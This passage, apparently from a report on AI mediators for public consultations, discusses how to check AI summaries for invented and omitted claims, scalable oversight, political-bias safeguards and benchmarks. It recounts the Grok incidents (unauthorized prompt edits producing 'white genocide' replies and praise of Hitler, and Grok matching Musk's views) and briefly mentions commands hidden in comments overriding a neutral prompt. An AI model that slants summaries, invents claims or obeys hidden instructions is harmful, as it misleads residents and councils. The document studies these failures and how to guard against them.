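If p is 1.3%, this is about 12%, close to the figure for Gemini 4 Argon. If p is 4%, it is about 34%. A buyer who compares one company's rate per claim with another's rate per summary could easily choose the worse model.

Some newer models may do worse because many of them reason at length before they answer. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models captured more of the important content but were no more faithful than other models, and sometimes less. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, had 93.9% of its claims supported, compared with 95.3% for the version without reasoning. However, the reasoning version covered 69% of the key facts, compared with 60% for the other. A council choosing between such models has to weigh the risk of invented demands against the risk of missing objections.

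### How good the checkers are

All these rates come from automated checkers, which can miss unsupported claims or flag claims that the source supports. Researchers usually account for both errors with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims left unflagged. A checker that guesses at random scores 50%.

Zhou and colleagues compared seven models with human judgments of whether claims were supported. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 75% to 87%, and the researchers used the best one for their study. At 87%, a model that never flagged a supported claim would still miss about a quarter of the unsupported ones.

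The best systems do less well on LLM-AggreFact, a broader test with 29,320 claims from 11 sets of documents. People labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. By mid-November 2026, the highest published average was about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson reached the same level with GauntletScore, which checks each claim with two fast models, then uses a third unless both are confident that the source supports the claim. It counts a contradiction only when two of the models agree. They are founders of the company that sells GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test and released its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recalculate the score.

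Averaged over the 11 sets, GauntletScore caught 77% of unsupported claims and kept 82% of supported ones. One of its fast models used alone caught 67% and kept 89%. The gap in catches was widest on news articles paired with summaries of several sentences, where GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims and the single model caught 21. GauntletScore made several of the extra catches by checking the summary one sentence at a time, which isolated a wrong detail in a text that was mostly right. But it still missed 24 of the 57, and a plausible consultation summary is likely to contain this kind of error.

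GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. This supports having code insert counts directly from the vote data, which avoids the need for such a check.

### What the council has to review

A council officer needs to know how many inventions will remain and how many flags someone will have to read. Suppose a long consultation report contains N claims, of which a share r are invented. The checker catches a share c of the inventions and wrongly flags a share f of the other claims. Then

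inventions that survive = N × r × (1 − c)

flags to review = N × [r × c + (1 − r) × f]

If 4% of 500 claims are invented, there are 20 invented claims and 480 sound ones. A checker that catches 90% of the invented claims finds 18 and misses 2. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound claims, it raises 24 false alarms, for 42 flags in total. Reviewers then check 42 claims instead of 500, and if they judge every flag correctly, the number of invented claims falls from 20 to 2.

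These rates are better than those of today's checkers on the benchmark. The table repeats the calculation with the rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured, first across all 11 sets and then on a set of meeting summaries, and rounds the results to whole claims.

| Checker | Inventions caught | Sound claims wrongly flagged | Inventions that survive | Flags to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 90% | 5% | 2 | 42 |
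| GauntletScore, all sets | 77% | 18% | 5 | 102 |
| Single model, all sets | 67% | 11% | 7 | 66 |
| GauntletScore, meetings | 73% | 12% | 5 | 72 |
| Single model, meetings | 65% | 3% | 7 | 26 |

On the meetings set, switching from the single model to GauntletScore means reading 46 more flags to catch one or two more invented claims. That may be worthwhile if the report will decide whether the wind farm goes ahead, but excessive if it only prepares for an evening discussion. The set contained only 150 unsupported claims, so the percentages could shift by several points with a larger sample.

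False alarms also become a larger share of the flags as summarising models improve. If 1% of the 500 claims were invented, the first checker in the table would raise about 29 flags, and only 4 or 5 of them would be correct. Hobbs and Hinson note that people learn to ignore a checker that raises false alarms. An officer who has dismissed ten flags in a row may dismiss the eleventh without opening the comment.

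The same arithmetic affects published error rates. The first checker flags 42 of 500 claims, or 8.4%, although only 4% are invented. A test that relied on this checker alone would produce an error rate more than double the true one.

Reviewers could save effort by skipping the claims that good checkers firmly agree are supported, and focusing on the rest. For about a fifth of the benchmark claims, GauntletScore's two fast models both gave high confidence that the source supported the claim, and they were right 98.7% of the time.

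### Groups too large to check by hand

A patient officer can manage a hundred comments, but nobody can keep thousands in mind, even to judge a single flag. Tessler and colleagues treat this as a case of scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of supervising a system whose work is too large or too difficult for people to judge directly. They discuss two general approaches.

In the first, another model criticises the draft. It might write that the draft mentions a compensation fund that no comment proposes. The reviewer can then search the comments for that proposal instead of rereading everything. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. Because a critic can be wrong, Tessler and colleagues also consider having models criticise each other's critiques or debate in front of a human judge. They describe the evidence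 for debate as promising but still developing.

The second approach is to split the task until each part is small enough for a person to check. An early project summarised whole books this way, using a version of GPT-3 that could process only about 1,500 words at a time. Sorting comments by topic also splits the task, but a popular topic can still contain thousands of comments.

Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the people into groups as well. For example, 1,000 residents could be divided among 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator drafts a statement for each table from its ten opinions. It then groups the tables into ten clusters and drafts a statement for each cluster from its ten table statements. Finally, it merges the ten cluster statements into one. This produces 111 statements, each drafted from only ten texts.

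A resident can check her own table's statement by reading nine other opinions. A journalist who doubts a sentence in the final statement can trace it through one cluster and one table, reading about 30 texts instead of 1,000. This makes the process much more transparent without requiring anyone to trust a second model.

Layers also allow invented claims to accumulate. Any invented claim that survives at one table becomes source material for the cluster, so it will pass a support check at the next layer. If each layer invented 4% of its claims and nobody removed any, only about 88% of the claims in the final statement would trace back to the residents (0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96). Each layer therefore needs its own checks, and a final check should compare the finished text with the original opinions.

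Minority views are at greater risk. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents object to the cost, and chance puts one of them at each table. If the mediator tends to leave out points raised by only one person in ten, the objection could disappear from all 100 table statements. It would then never reach the clusters, although a tenth of the town holds it. Seating these residents together would preserve their view at ten tables, but the organisers' seating plan would then influence the result.

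The proposal is largely untested. The Habermas Machine experiments used groups of up to five people, and Tessler and colleagues say layered aggregation needs testing in real settings. They also worry that a system rewarded for winning approval from a very large group would write short, bland statements. A support check won't prevent this, because bland statements pass it easily.

### Tracing the compensation fund

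We can follow the invented demand from the wind-farm draft through all nine steps. Suppose no commenter mentions a fund, and a homeowner below the ridge asks in comment 17, "Who is going to pay me if my house loses half its value?"

The pipeline numbers the comment as 17 and sorts it under house prices. The model then summarises that topic and writes, "Residents want the developer to set up a compensation fund for households near the turbines." The model was restricted to the comments on house prices but still invented this demand, because the idea of a fund came from pretraining and fit with comment 17.

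A missing count gives the first warning if the council's template requires a number beside every demand. The code has no number to enter, because no comment proposes a fund and nobody has voted on one. The citation check is less useful because the model can cite comment 17, which exists and concerns money. The quotation check does not apply because the sentence contains no quotation marks.

The second model then compares the claim with comment 17. A strict checker would mark it as unsupported, since asking who will pay is different from demanding a fund. A lenient one might accept it as a reasonable inference. At the rates measured on meeting summaries, GauntletScore would miss an unsupported claim about 27% of the time and the single model about 35%. This claim may be harder to catch than average because the inference is so natural.

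If the checker flags the sentence, an officer reads one comment and replaces the sentence with something like "One resident asked who would pay if house prices fell." If the checker misses it, the council can still send the sentence to the person who wrote comment 17, and should ask whether she said this rather than whether she agrees with it.

The sentence would be more likely to be published with the first version of Jigsaw's library. It would probably appear among the themes, where Jigsaw documents no citations, and no second model would check it first.

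### Errors that pass every check

All these checks trace sentences in the draft back to their sources, so they can't detect what the draft leaves out. If the summary never mentions the six residents who object to the cost, every claim in it can still be supported, and no check will flag the omission.

Omission is also much more common than invention. Zhou and colleagues found that the 28 models they tested covered between 42% and 82% of the key facts in a conversation. In GPT-4o's meeting summaries, 97.6% of the claims were supported, but only 36.5% of the key facts were included. A council that checked only whether claims were supported would miss these omissions.

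Some omissions happen before the model writes anything. The second version of Jigsaw's library puts comments that fit no topic into a category called "Other", which Jigsaw says final reports often exclude. An unusual objection is more likely than a common one to end up there. The order in which the model reads the comments can also affect the summary, according to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, so two councils with identical comments could publish different summaries.

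A check for omissions has to start from the comments and look for each one in the draft. Since every comment has a number, code can list those that no sentence cites, and an officer can read the list. Zhou and colleagues use a more thorough method, compiling the key facts first and then looking for each one in the summary. This requires someone to decide which facts are key. When their experts judged borderline facts independently, their agreement scored 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but a supporter and an opponent of the wind farm could still often disagree about what matters.

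Wrong emphasis and softened language are harder to detect, because a draft can have both even if it cites every comment and the comments support every claim. A support checker would probably accept "concerns about visual impact" as a paraphrase of "desecration". The residents who wrote the comments are more likely to notice, which is another reason to show them the draft.

The false claim that turbine noise causes cancer passes these checks because residents really made it. A sentence reporting it will have valid citations and accurate quotations, and those residents will confirm that the draft represents them correctly. To catch the error, the council would also need to check the claim against medical evidence and decide what the draft should say about it.

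## Safeguards against taking sides

A draft can report the residents' comments accurately and still favour one side through its wording. Suppose that 60 residents support the wind farm, 40 oppose it, and the developer has promised in writing to pay the town a yearly sum. A mediating model could summarise this in either of two ways:

> Draft A: "Although 40 residents raised concerns, such as the effect on the view, 60 support the wind farm and note that the developer would pay the town every year."

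> Draft B: "Although 60 residents support the wind farm and claim that the developer would pay the town every year, 40 oppose it, and some call it a 'desecration' of the ridge."

Everything in both drafts is true, and a support checker would pass both. But "although" plays down whichever group comes first, and the sentence ends on the other group's case. In Draft A, the supporters "note" the payment and the opponents have "concerns." In Draft B, the supporters only "claim" the payment, while the opponents oppose the project, and the draft keeps the strong word they used.

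*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques of this kind, including the undercutting conjunction and the loaded verb. It points out that the bias is visible only across many answers. A town that receives one draft therefore has to do most of its prevention before the model reads the first comment.

### System prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or operator places before every conversation and that takes precedence over what the user writes. It is the easiest safeguard to apply, because changing it only means editing text. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the rules in the system prompt for Claude, the company's chatbot. Claude should not offer unsolicited political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should be able to describe each side's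 views in a way that side would recognise. Anthropic reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference but is "not a foolproof method".

Written instructions can make answers worse in other ways. In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) asked PaLM 2, an older Google model, questions on controversial topics. Telling the model to answer neutrally raised the share of neutral answers from 40% to 81%. But it also raised the share of oversimplified answers from 37% to 58%, so the model may have become more neutral partly by saying less.

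Phan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without Anthropic's public prompt. They asked the model for matching one-sided texts, such as an argument that gun control is wrong and an argument that gun rights are wrong. Another model scored how symmetrical the wording was and how helpful each answer was. The prompt raised symmetry from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. This loss probably matters less for a mediator than for a private assistant, since a council wants a summary of both sides rather than a one-sided essay.

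Anthropic adds this prompt to conversations in its app, but not to tools that customers build on Claude. A council that commissions a mediator from a software company therefore has to make sure somebody writes a prompt for it.

Other instructions, such as commands hidden in comments, can also counteract a neutral prompt. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to protect summaries from biased instructions. When the model received a single biased instruction, asking it to reason step by step brought its summaries close to the neutral baseline. For more elaborate attacks, the researchers had the model repeatedly revise its summary to remove slanted passages.

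### Training for neutrality

Training changes the model itself, so its effects remain even if an operator forgets the prompt. In character training, Anthropic describes the traits it wants and rewards the model for answers that fit them. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is respecting traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints.

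Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024 and calls the process experimental. Its published tests don't measure the effect of the training alone, because the Claude models tested also had the system prompt. The traits also leave a lot to the model's judgment. One forbids rhetoric that could "unduly" alter people's political views, while Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. A resident's request for help with a persuasive letter to the council might fall under either rule.

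Stronger evidence supports fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. Hoffmann and colleagues had four writers of different backgrounds produce 300 answers on controversial topics, some neutral and some deliberately slanted, and criticise one another's work. Annotators rated each answer for neutrality. The researchers trained PaLM 2 on the 132 best answers. They then trained a second model to predict the ratings, and rewarded PaLM 2 for answers that this model rated highly.

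| Version of PaLM 2 | Neutral | Has supporting details | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | 56% | 37% |
| With a written instruction | 81% | 37% | 58% |
| Instruction and training on the best answers | 97% | 58% | 31% |
| Instruction, best answers and predicted ratings | 99% | 85% | 8% |

Results were about as good on 30 topics outside the training set. An automated rater produced these figures, and it disagreed with the human labels on 5% of the original examples, so the increase from 97% to 99% deserves little weight. The gains in detail are much larger and suggest that fine-tuning can reverse the loss of detail caused by the instruction.

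Hoffmann and colleagues left out topics on which scientists agree, and they treated widespread moral positions as equal to peer-reviewed studies. This approach suits disputes about values better than the claim about cancer.

Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on matched political material. For each topic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning text. Gemini then judged where each of Qwen's answers fell between the two, and the training rewarded answers near the midpoint:

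reward = balance × helpfulness

A model trained only for balance learns to hedge and refuse, so the two scores are multiplied, and a refusal scores zero however balanced it is. On a separate set of prompts, the model was rewarded for helpfulness alone. After training on about 1,000 prompts in all, the symmetry of Qwen's wording rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

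These gains are large, but the helpfulness score is an average over all answers, so it could be high even if the model treats one side better. Qwen also improved on a separate test that compares the sides using paired requests. Neither main score measures factual accuracy, and a model that readily supplies evidence for any position may invent some of it.

The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as the midpoint. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if Gemini's left-leaning and right-leaning texts are lopsided, the trained model will learn a skewed midpoint. The training was meant to change Qwen's wording, but it also moved the model's policy preferences towards the centre of American politics. Fisher and colleagues argued that the centre is itself a political position.

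Fine-tuning a model on one political topic can change its stance on others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned four models on single political topics and looked for "political neurons", separating those that act across topics from those tied to one. A developer who tunes a mediator on energy disputes should therefore also test it on other topics, such as housing and policing.

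### Changing activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can feed the model pairs of opposing political statements and find the direction in which the two sets of activations differ. While the model writes, they push its activations along that direction:

new activations = old activations + α × v

Here v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. This method, called activation steering, needs no retraining. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the same operation can push a model left or right, so it is as useful for creating slant as for removing it.

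Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, tested two versions of steering on small open models. The first combined directions from several layers and cut measured slant by about 50% on social issues, but by less than 5% on economic issues. The second used a single layer and cut slant by up to about 30% on economic issues, but had almost no effect on social ones. A wind farm raises both kinds of issue. The benefit declined once the steering strength, α, went above 1.

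Their main measure of slant counts words from short lists, such as "equality" on one side and "traditional" on the other. A text with none of these words scores as perfectly neutral, as both wind-farm drafts at the start of this section would. The measure of quality is also crude, since it covers length, repetition and grammar but not truth. Even so, it showed a loss of quality in some Punjabi answers on economic questions.

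A later version of steering adjusts the push to the model's confidence, so that uncertain answers change less. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) evaluated models in 33 languages and found that this version brought most languages close to neutral with little loss of quality. However, they define neutral by a questionnaire that reduces politics to two axes, and they use English as the reference for every other language. They tested only models with about 7 billion parameters and did not have people judge the results. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It is promising as a research tool, but a council has little reason to rely on it yet.

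### Formats, sources and refusals

A fixed output format limits the model's choices about space and order. The council could require one paragraph for each side, of equal length, with the number of comments beside every point. Code can check all of this. Hoffmann and colleagues used a format of one or two short paragraphs and accepted that it made the output less complete. A two-sided layout can also hide people who fit neither side, such as a resident who would accept four turbines but not twelve. It doesn't control the choice of verbs like "note" and "claim" either, so the council needs a separate rule that the same verb introduces both sides' arguments.

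Rules for choosing sources matter most when a mediator searches the web. In 2025, the prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called for sources representing "all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Yet Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering, though nothing in the prompt asked it to. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, when asked what it thinks, the model searched for the views of xAI or Musk so that it could match them. Since a broad rule about diversity didn't prevent this, a closed list of sources would be safer for the town. The model could be limited to the residents' comments, the planning documents, and a few studies that both sides had a chance to nominate.

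Refusal is a safeguard only if the model refuses both sides equally. In an example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 received the same hostile request about two religions. It wrote a long, sweeping critique of Christianity, but declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered a narrower critique instead.

A mediating model should base refusals on the task, never on the side involved. It could decline to recommend for or against the wind farm, whoever asks. It should still summarise angry comments, because otherwise a resident's objection would disappear from the record. If a comment contains abuse or a threat, the model can pass it to an officer.

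### What happened to Grok

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how users of X often ask Grok to settle arguments, so Grok already mediates public debate. In February 2025, users discovered that a change to its system prompt had briefly blocked it from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed the change on an employee.

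On 14 May somebody changed Grok's prompt again. For several hours Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) mentions one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the edit bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent staff from changing them without review, and have a team watch for problems around the clock.

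In early July, xAI gave Grok new instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

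Late on 7 July, an update to the software around Grok added old instructions to its prompt. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI apologised and blamed three of the added lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another had it reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremists. The site *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full list, which also included an instruction to stick strongly to "truth-seeking and neutrality".

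xAI deleted the added lines, simulated the threads that had triggered the replies to confirm the repair, and introduced more monitoring and pre-release checks. It also kept editing the public prompt. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, show that xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July. On 15 July it added a rule that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

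The New York Times measured the effect of such edits by asking Grok 41 political questions under prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the results. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok without the prompt gave much more neutral answers. The test is small, but it is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant and that even its writers couldn't fully predict an edit's effects.

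### Controlling changes

One safeguard is to publish the prompt, as xAI had promised in May. But in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that the July line about offending people was missing from the published history. He argues that xAI should publish each new prompt automatically instead of manually. A council could go further and have its software log the complete text sent to the model for every draft. Such a log would have shown the added lines even though they came from other code.

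The May incident shows that a review rule is weak if one person can bypass it. The council's software should reject any edit that a second person hasn't approved, and the log should record who made the change, who approved it and why.

Re-testing has to cover the whole system. xAI tested its models and prompts before release, yet the July fault came from the surrounding software. After any change, the council could run the mediator on a fixed set of old consultations and on mirrored copies in which supporters and opponents swap numbers and arguments. If the mediator still writes that opponents "claim" and supporters "note" after the swap, it is treating the sides differently. Each test needs several runs because the output is partly random. Neumann and colleagues found that developers rarely report any systematic evaluation of their system prompts.

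The underlying model can change too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended this change, and Grok 3 is no longer available for testing. A council should therefore keep the same model version throughout a consultation and save its test results, since it may not be able to repeat the tests later.

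Outsiders may be able to detect some changes without access to the log. *Don't Change My View* (2025) developed an audit for ideological changes to a system prompt and tested it on Grok 4's published prompt, which the researchers had altered to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the audit works on long commercial prompts, but the researchers tested only one such alteration.

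### Who writes the rules

The main objection to all these safeguards is that whoever writes the instructions sets the model's politics. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor quoted by PolitiFact, says that all models are "aligned" to some set of ideals or preferences. Anthropic wrote Claude's traits, four writers produced Google's examples, and Gemini supplied the two ends of the scale for Qwen. In the town, the council, which may want the wind farm, would write the prompt. Telling the model to be neutral doesn't answer the objection, since Grok had that instruction on the day it praised Hitler.

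The best reply is to accept that somebody has to write the rules, and to let other people see and challenge them. An opponent of the wind farm can't inspect a council officer's private sympathies, but if the council publishes its instruction to put every comment into calm, plain language, she can object that this weakens her side's case and propose that the model quote strong phrases instead. The council can then run both versions on the same comments and publish the two drafts, so that residents can see the difference they are arguing about.

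This reply is stronger for prompts than for training. A prompt is short and in ordinary language, whereas a company may publish a list of traits without the examples, ratings and rewards used to train them into the model. Residents can still test such a model from the outside, but they can't change its training. Publishing the prompt alone also gives them little control over it if the council rejects every objection.

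## Tests of models on controlled political texts

Residents can compare two drafts of a summary to see how a rule affects their own comments, but this does not show how often a model breaks the rule. Researchers measure that with benchmarks that give many models the same texts. The two closest to a mediator's work are Polistemics, which tests how models explain a party's position to a voter, and DeliberationBank, which tests how they summarise hundreds of opinions.

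### Party positions with altered evidence

Peters and colleagues built Polistemics from the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer questionnaires for the 2025 German and Dutch elections, in which parties said whether they agreed with policy statements and explained why. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote 485 of these explanations, from 15 parties, as passages of four to six sentences that open with the party's stance. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash each passage as evidence and asked what the party thought of the statement. They repeated the questions with the evidence altered in five ways.

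| Condition | What the model received | Average score, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The party's passage | 97% |
| Noisy | The passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of clear |
| Counterfactual | An opposing party's passage under this party's name | Within 1 point of clear |
| Absent | No passage | 86% |
| Vague | The passage rewritten to hide the party's stance | 85% |
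| Contradictory | The passage plus one that takes the opposite stance, both under this party's name | 80% |

To choose the opposing passages, the researchers measured how far apart any two parties were:

distance = average of |p − q| over all statements both parties answered

Here p and q are the two parties' answers, coded as 1 for agree, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for disagree. The contradictory passage came from the closest party that took the opposite stance, which made it hard to dismiss as a mistake. The counterfactual passage came from the most distant one.

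Each answer receives up to three scores, based on 13 yes-or-no questions. The faithfulness score covers whether the answer captures the party's stance and reasons, and whether it adds claims, merges two opposed stances into a compromise or uses irrelevant passages. The impartiality score covers whether it praises or criticises the stance, adds loaded language, softens the party's language or presents the party's opinions as facts. The calibration score covers whether it commits to a definite stance, hedges, states the limits of the evidence or relies on outside knowledge. The model should commit to a stance without hedging in the condition with clear evidence, and hedge without committing in the condition with vague evidence.

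Three smaller models from other developers (Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5) answer every question, and the verdict of at least two of them counts. Each score is the share of its questions that the answers pass, and the three scores have equal weight:

condition score = (faithfulness + impartiality + calibration) / 3

When the evidence is absent, only calibration counts toward the score. The overall result is the geometric mean of the condition scores, which a single low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. In the German test, Claude scored 91.8%, GPT 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%.

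Impartiality averaged about 98% and calibration about 85%. The high impartiality score makes performance under the harder conditions look better than it was. If impartiality was also about 98% with contradictory evidence, where the condition score was 80%, faithfulness and calibration must have averaged only about 71%.

### Failures with missing or unclear evidence

When the evidence was absent, GPT always reported this and gave no answer. Claude and Qwen almost always reported it too, but then often answered from memory, which lowered their scores to 83% and 74%, respectively. Of these answers from memory, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's actual stance.

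It is debatable whether this behaviour deserves a penalty. The prompt required the models to say when they couldn't find an answer in the evidence, but it didn't forbid them to use other knowledge. Some voters might prefer a clearly labelled guess to no answer. However, parties change their positions after a model's training ends, and a voter can't tell which answers from training data are out of date. A council has a stronger reason to insist on abstention, because a model's training data won't include residents' views on a new wind farm.

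The models also relied on memory more for some parties than for others. When given no evidence, Qwen scored 28 points lower for Die Linke, a left-wing German party, than for the other parties, and it answered from memory most often for Die Linke.

For the vague condition, Gemini rewrote each passage in the style of an evasive politician, for example by making the party's support depend on something nobody could measure. The models often read a stance into these passages. Only 61% of answers to the voter mentioned the limits of the evidence, and about a quarter added claims missing from the passage. The compensation fund in the wind-farm draft was a similar addition. Checking each claim against its source should catch many such additions, but it won't make the model point out when a text is unclear.

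When two passages contradicted each other, GPT and Qwen often committed to the first. Claude mentioned both but covered neither fully. The first passage tended to match the party's real position, so the models may have favoured it because it came first or because it agreed with information from their training. The German test can't separate these explanations.

This result matters to a council because conflicting texts are normal in a public consultation. But those conflicts are between different residents, which may be easier for a model to report than two opposite statements from one party.

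### Softened language

The impartiality score of 98% can also make softening look rarer than it is, because it averages five questions and four of them caused few problems. If every answer passed those four, softening could occur in one answer in ten and the average would still be 98%. The judges' individual verdicts are consistent with this, since they found softening in 9% to 17% of the answers they read.

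In the German test, GPT softened the most. Softening affected the far-right AfD most and the centre-left SPD least. Peters and colleagues suggest that models pull all political language towards the same neutral style, so a party that already writes in that style loses little. Softening became more common in the counterfactual condition, where the pass rate fell by about 13 points. A summary could therefore weaken the wind-farm opponents' case more than the supporters', even if nobody told the model to use calm language.

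The size of the effect is uncertain because the models received passages rewritten by Gemini, not the parties' own words. The rewriting roughly doubled the density of intensifying words such as "absolutely" and "extremely", so an answer that tones a passage down may bring it closer to the original. The differences between parties are more reliable because they persisted when the researchers compared passages that Gemini had lengthened by similar amounts.

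The researchers also replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A" and changed nothing else. GPT then softened the German passages less, and the AfD's result improved the most. This is good evidence that the name itself caused part of the softening. Asking for answers in English also narrowed the gaps between parties.

When the evidence was vague, hiding the names slightly improved faithfulness and calibration for most parties but made GPT and Qwen do worse on BSW, a newer German party. A council could still remove residents' names and affiliations before the model reads their comments, and compare the resulting draft with one based on the full comments.

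### The Dutch results and the missing human check

The Dutch test supports the main finding. The three models finished in the same order, and the same conditions were the hardest, although scores were higher and the gaps between parties smaller. Unlike in the German test, the models showed no preference for the first of two contradictory passages. Hiding party names changed softening only when the models answered in English, and then by half as much as in the German test. The models' difficulty with unclear evidence therefore looks general, while the effect of party names may depend on the country, the language or the parties involved.

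No human checked the judges' verdicts. The judges agreed closely on most questions, but three models can make the same mistake. They agreed least about softening, where all three gave the same verdict on only 76% of answers. When a judge assessed the same answer again, its verdict on softening often changed. Peters and colleagues therefore interpret only the differences in softening between parties and conditions, not the absolute rates.

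The scoring also treats all errors alike, so a small unsupported detail counts as much as an invented central argument. Each model answered each question once, with one fixed prompt. The benchmark is more useful for finding situations where models fail than for predicting how often a particular voting tool will mislead someone.

### Hundreds of opinions in one summary

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, researchers began building DeliberationBank by asking 300 Americans for their opinions, in their own words, on each of ten topics. Half the topics were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and half were open questions, such as how to improve tipping. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

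A separate group of 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each person wrote an opinion on the topic, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. Each person also compared the summary with another one on the same topic.

The researchers used 3,600 of these judgments to train a small model called DeliberationJudge. It reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. This let them test 18 summarising models on sets of 10 to 300 opinions and score every summary against every opinion in the set.

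The models' overall average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest version of Qwen3 to 0.62 for GPT-5-mini. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, after which extra opinions made little difference. A model that can read a council's 1,000 comments at once may therefore not make good use of them all.

### How far minority opinions lose out

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two topics, the Trump administration's tariffs and how AI has changed people's lives. They asked respondents whether they thought most Americans held a different view, and counted those who said yes as the minority.

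All the models represented the minority less well. The gap was about 0.02 on AI and reached 0.08 on tariffs, which is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale that people used. The tariff gap is also slightly larger than the difference between the best and worst models' overall averages, so choosing a better model may do little to close it.

People can be wrong about whether others share their view, so the researchers also used software to find opinions that stood apart from the rest on all ten topics. These opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the others, or 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the gap was about 0.001. The average gap for each of the 18 models was between 0.031 and 0.040.

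This is strong evidence that coverage differed consistently, but it doesn't show how much of the difference was unfair. An unusual opinion will resemble almost any short summary less closely than a common one does. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support would also produce a gap. Human-written summaries of the same opinions would have been a useful comparison, but the study had none. The gap is also an average, so it can't show whether the models mentioned most minority opinions briefly or left some out completely.

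### Whether the order of comments matters

The introduction to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among the study's findings, but a test in the revised paper's appendix doesn't support this. When GPT-5-mini and a version of Qwen3 summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, those near the top did no better or worse overall than those further down. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) also found that order had minimal effects on summaries of political news.

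*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models on summarising 50 European Parliament debates. Another model tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured speakers near the end and left out many in the middle. Speaking position had the least effect on GPT-5's summaries.

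The type of text may explain the difference. Short comments often repeat one another, so a model can overlook the 400th comment and still include its point because the 12th made it too. Speeches are longer, and Cunningham and colleagues counted a speech as represented only if the summary linked its content to the right speaker. Order therefore matters more for a council that receives a few long submissions from named organisations. The council can shuffle the submissions, run the model again and compare the drafts.

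### How well model judges agree with people

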